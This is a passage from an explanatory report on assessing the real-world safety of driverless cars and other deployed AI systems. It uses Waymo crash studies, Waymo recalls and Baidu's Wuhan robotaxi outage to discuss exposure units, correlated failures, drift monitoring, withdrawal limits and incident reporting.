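| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 1.0 to 2.3 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
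| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 0.4 to 2.5 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 0.4 to 13 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

IIHS's own announcement, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the 4% higher crash rate for Austin and warns that the sample was small. At the human rate, the expected number of crashes there was 1.9, and Waymo had two. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 4% higher, so the Austin figure is not evidence in either direction.

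San Francisco had enough crashes that its weaker result needs an explanation. Streetsblog USA (2026), which argues that the average human driver sets far too low a bar, suggests that differences in what gets reported to the police may account for it. The study's injury figures support this. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the human crashes on record involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which is what we would expect if San Francisco's drivers and police rarely recorded minor damage. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reporting, $300 instead of $1,000. For injury crashes alone, which people report more consistently, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, though that figure is based on only five crashes.

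The researchers couldn't adjust for speed limit or time of day, because nobody publishes miles driven by either measure for Waymo or human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives mostly on slow streets, they account for some of its advantage. But 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so it may also drive more at night, which is riskier.

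Empty cars also lower the injury rate, since 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. The lower rate is partly a real benefit, because fewer people are exposed to crashes, but it doesn't show that a passenger is 81% safer.

The results also vary by type of crash, and some counts are very small. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another car twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. They were involved in three crashes with cyclists, slightly above the human rate, with a range from 62% below that rate to nearly four times it. They had no fatal crashes, but only 1.1 would be expected at the human rate, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

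The study doesn't compare Waymo with careful drivers. But careful drivers would have to crash 60% less often than average to match even the upper end of Waymo's range.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo regularly updates its own comparison with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected of average human drivers (82% fewer), and about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 (95% fewer).

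The 82% is close to the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found, although the two studies counted differently. Waymo counts every crash in which anyone claimed an injury, so its cars' rate is 0.67 per million miles, more than twice the institute's 0.28. But it also uses a much higher human rate, 3.77 instead of 1.49, which includes an estimate for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

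In San Francisco the methods agree less well. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes there is 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the institute's 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest presumably comes from geography, because the institute's San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's benchmark reflects where its cars drive within the dense city. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, and the company publishes the data needed to repeat it. But the reduction is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by the institute's, so the size of the benefit in any one city is less certain than its direction.

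Waymo has now driven enough miles in Austin to settle the question that two crashes there couldn't. After 21 million miles in the city, its injury rate is 84% below its human benchmark. Waymo's headline figures, however, are averages across every software version and a changing mix of streets. Phoenix supplied 56% of the miles in the IIHS study but 34% of the 271 million driven up to June 2026, and the cars drove more than a third of that total in the first half of 2026.

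Raw crash counts would be worse because they can rise as a fleet grows. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) points out that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

Two gaps in Waymo's data matter most in deciding whether its cars are safe enough. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles to compare them. Its comparison also covers only surface streets. Its freeway mileage is limited, and freeway driving caused it the most trouble with regulators in 2026.

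### What a crash rate leaves out

A car can behave dangerously for months without hitting anyone. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls over how its cars behave in particular situations. A software recall usually means an update or a restriction, and the owner keeps the cars. Each of the five recalls involved a condition that testing before deployment had missed or hadn't covered well enough. The last column gives a test that might have exposed it.

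| Recall | Cars | What they did | A test that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | Keep the bus loading for much longer than usual |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water on faster roads but didn't always stop | Approach water of different depths at 40 miles an hour |
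| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway work zones and kept driving at speed | Close a lane while another hazard pushes the car towards it |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Repeat the June test with layouts that the engineers who wrote the fix haven't seen |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Didn't stay stopped for police hand signals | Have an officer hold traffic at a green light |

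NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that recognised a school bus and stopped, but then drove past it too soon. A test that ended when the car stopped would have passed them. Every affected car had the new software by the time Waymo filed the report on 10 December. A month later in Austin, a Waymo drove past a loading school bus after a remote assistant wrongly answered the car's query, so the update had fixed only one cause of the failure.

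The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek, where crews recovered it four days later, and that someone had to pull another empty Waymo out of high water in the same city on 4 April. If both incidents had the same cause, a rule that took the cars off the road in heavy rain after one such event would have taken effect 16 days earlier. Waymo's first remedy was such a restriction. According to NHTSA (2026), it tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

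Work zones provide the best evidence on whether a fix lasts. Waymo paused freeway rides in May. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that at least 13 entries into closed freeways, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, led to the June recall. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, the software either failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A copy of the regulator's record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), says that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, though press reports say it resumed in July.

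On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). These incidents led California to ban Waymo from its freeways, and the regulator noted that earlier corrections hadn't prevented a recurrence (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo issued two recalls that November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026) counted 11 entries that led to the new recall, and the permanent fix for closed lanes wasn't ready at the time (*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

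None of these freeway entries would change Waymo's published crash rates, because its comparison leaves out freeways. The company also says the entries on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

Neither 13 entries nor 11 gives a failure rate, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many closed lanes its cars met and avoided. Miles are the wrong denominator for this failure. Suppose the fleet drives four million miles a week, 5% of them on freeways, and meets one closure every 2,000 freeway miles, or 100 closures a week. If one car a week drives into a closure, the fleet gets one closure in 100 wrong and endangers the people working there, but the rate per mile is only one in four million. It would be better to divide such failures by the number of closures encountered, school buses met or police signals received, which should be countable from the cars' logs.

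Blocked roads need a different unit of measurement. A robotaxi that blocks a junction for 20 minutes may never be hit, but it can delay an ambulance, as happened during the San Francisco blackout. An operator could report how many minutes its cars blocked a lane, how many cars were stopped at the same time, and any delay to emergency services. Data on those delays must also come from the fire and ambulance services, since the operator may not know whom its cars delayed.

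### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu, the Chinese technology company, stalled on busy roads in Wuhan. At least 100 cars were affected, a traffic officer said in a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and reported no injuries. The doors worked, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media said some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

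The cause is still uncertain. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety rule to stop where they were. It also says that several other vehicles then hit stopped cars from behind. A passenger's account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) fits that explanation. He says a screen displayed a promise of help within five minutes. After ten, he pressed the emergency button, and an employee told him that the network had failed. But FintecDaily notes that five months later, Baidu still hadn't published the cause or what it had changed.

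These failures were correlated, which an average rate almost completely hides. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu's cars had by then driven more than 190 million kilometres without a safety driver, and that the Wuhan fleet had more than 1,000 cars. If these 100 stops had been the only ones, the rate would be one per 1.9 million kilometres, which sounds excellent.

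Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars covers 200,000 kilometres a day, or 200 kilometres per car. At one stop in 1.9 million kilometres, independent failures would strand one car about every nine or ten days, which one recovery crew could handle. A hundred such stops would take more than two and a half years. In Wuhan they happened in a single evening and left about a tenth of the fleet standing in traffic. Simultaneous stops can close a city's ring road in a way that scattered stops can't, even when the average distance between stops is the same.

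The average improved after the outage, even though the Wuhan service was suspended the next day. FintecDaily reported that Baidu's driverless total had passed 240 million kilometres by its second-quarter results, so the same 100 stops averaged one every 2.4 million kilometres. The Wuhan service did not return until August, and then only in outer districts.

Adding cars to a fleet doesn't provide more evidence about how often the whole fleet fails at once. If one server can stop every car, the fleet is in effect a single system, and the relevant exposure is how long it has been running. By the rule of three, three years without such a failure support only the claim that it happens no more than about once a year. Growing from 100 to 10,000 cars multiplies the miles by 100 but doesn't change that limit, and the next outage strands up to 100 times as many people.

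The choice of unit also affects incident lists. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu has one entry for Wuhan, compiled from three reports. Someone who counts entries would give a hundred cars stopped at once the same weight as a single collision. A fleet operator should therefore report, along with any average, the largest number of systems that failed together and how long they took to recover.

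Stopping on a ring road exposes passengers to the traffic behind them, so it isn't a safe stop in any useful sense. That holds even if the cars had run a safety check and stopped as a deliberate precaution, as an industry insider quoted by FintecDaily argued they probably had. Such a stop can also distort the crash record, because a car that runs into a stationary robotaxi is recorded as the striking vehicle. In the IIHS study, other cars rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers' cars, but the plausible range ran from 65% less to 3% more. The benefit is therefore much less certain than for crashes in which Waymo's car was the striking vehicle.

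An operator can test for a shared failure without waiting for one. It can cut the connection to a group of test cars on a closed road, in a tunnel, at a junction and on a bridge, and record where each one stops. It can also list everything all the cars depend on, such as a map server, a login service or a mobile network, and switch each off in turn in a simulator. The cars' software belongs on the list too. The regulator estimated that 100% of the cars in the flood recall had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), since every car was running the same software. Releasing an update to 1% of the fleet first limits how many cars can fail together and leaves the rest for comparison.

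### Monitor for drift and set limits in advance

The evidence supporting a deployment becomes outdated over time. Drift is a gradual change in the inputs, the right answers or the system, and it can raise the failure rate without any obvious event. For example, a pharmacy chain may redesign its labels, or a model supplier may replace the version behind an app without telling the developer. Each kind of change needs a different check.

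The developer can detect changes in the inputs by tracking simple properties, such as brightness, language or the share of medicine labels, and comparing them every week with the material used in testing. It can detect changes in the system by running the same private set of test cases every night. Neither check detects a change in the right answers, as when a new traffic layout makes last year's correct route illegal. Someone has to keep grading new cases from real use to catch those changes.

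Suppose a photo app had an error rate of 4.5% at release, and experts grade a random 400 answers each month. If the rate hasn't changed, they should expect 18 errors a month, and an alarm set at 31 would almost never go off by chance. If the rate doubles, the alarm has about an 83% chance of going off in the first month. If the rate rises by half, to 6.75%, that chance is only about 24%. Three separate monthly checks would catch this smaller change 56% of the time. Pooling the three months and setting the alarm at 76 errors in 1,200 answers would raise this to about 74%. A developer should run the monthly check to catch sudden changes and the pooled check to catch slow ones.

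Serious harms are too rare to monitor in this way. Waymo's fleet now drives about 3.9 million miles a week and has had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 271 million miles. At that rate, it should have about two a year. A software release that doubled the risk would raise that to four or five, which chance could easily produce. Changes in the rate of more common crashes also take a long time to detect. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate fell by a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 figure is based on 16 crashes, and chance could account for the difference.

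The field record therefore can't replace testing after each update. Every failure found in use should become a permanent test, with variations, that each new version has to pass before release. The work-zone recalls show why variations matter. An updated system can handle the thirteen closures engineers have studied and still fail at a fourteenth where the cones are placed differently.

The developer should also decide in advance what will trigger withdrawal, and make the withdrawal as narrow as the fault allows. The limits below are examples.

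| Signal | What to withdraw |
|---|---|
| One car drives into a closed work zone | All cars from that kind of road, until engineers know why |
| Two wrong doses on the same kind of packaging | Dose reading for that packaging |
| More than 30 errors in a monthly sample of 400 | The latest update |
| An agent pays someone whom its user never named | Its permission to make payments |
| More than 1% of a city's cars stop at once | New trips in that city |
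| The logs or the connection that supply these signals fail | Anything that relied on them |

One event is enough in the first row because the cars share their software. If one robotaxi misses a row of cones, every other car in the fleet may do the same at the next closure, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence of how other people drive. According to Freedom Bunker, seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May alone.

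Outside authorities can set such limits too. The blog reports that rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let California's regulator impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet, such as the freeway ban. Targeted restrictions matter because a regulator that can only suspend a whole service has a strong reason to hesitate.

### What has to be reported

The American rules produce the most useful public data on automated cars, but they were designed to find defects. NHTSA's order covers crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Nearly all the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read were at least partly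 redacted, and some were redacted completely. The data also don't distinguish a remote employee who gives advice from one who drives the car.

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month by city, separately for driverless and supervised driving. They also want one main record per crash, standard codes for damage and injury, and a clear statement of who or what was driving just before impact. With those changes, anyone could recalculate the comparison in an afternoon. Their own method of reading every description can't keep up with a growing fleet. None of these changes would record a car that enters a work zone and hits nothing. The public learns about such events mainly through recalls, police and passengers' phones.

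The system also depends on companies' honesty. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise later settled with NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully.

In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. It covers harm to health and property even without a collision, so in that respect it is broader than the American order. But the duty has been postponed, and the Act isn't the main law for automated cars.

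In China, the clearest response to the Wuhan incident is a draft mandatory national standard for how cars must behave. According to 凤凰网, its drafters completed it on 16 June 2026 and submitted it for approval, and it would require a car to handle a lost connection or a failed request for remote help with its own systems. This addresses the reported fault directly, and an inspector can test it by cutting the car's connection. Public reporting is weaker. Wuhan's transport authority said in April that it would publish the findings of its investigation, but FintecDaily's September account of the restart mentions none.

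Visual assistants and computer-use agents have no equivalent of the American crash data. Police don't file a report when an app misreads a dose, and no state database records how often blind people without the app take the wrong tablet. The AI Incident Database accepts reports about any AI system, but someone must first notice a failure and write about it.

Users complain too rarely to fill the gap. Suppose the app that reads medicine labels for 100,000 blind people makes 100 dangerous misreadings a year, the most its bar allows. If users notice 40% of them and report one in 20 of those they notice, the developer receives an average of two reports a year. If dangerous misreadings double, the developer can expect four reports, an increase that could easily be chance.

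These systems are easier to monitor than cars in one respect. Requests and tasks usually pass through the developer's servers, so developers of apps and agents already have the kind of exposure data that Teoh and colleagues had to get from a single willing company. A developer could publish the number of requests by kind, the share declined, the error rate in a graded random sample, and the version that produced each figure. For an agent, it could also publish the number of payments, deletions and messages, and how many of these users reversed. Grading needs users' consent, because their photographs show their homes and prescriptions, and the agent's screenshots show their accounts. A panel of a few thousand volunteers, paid to keep their packaging and let experts check a sample of their requests, would provide better evidence than millions of unchecked requests.
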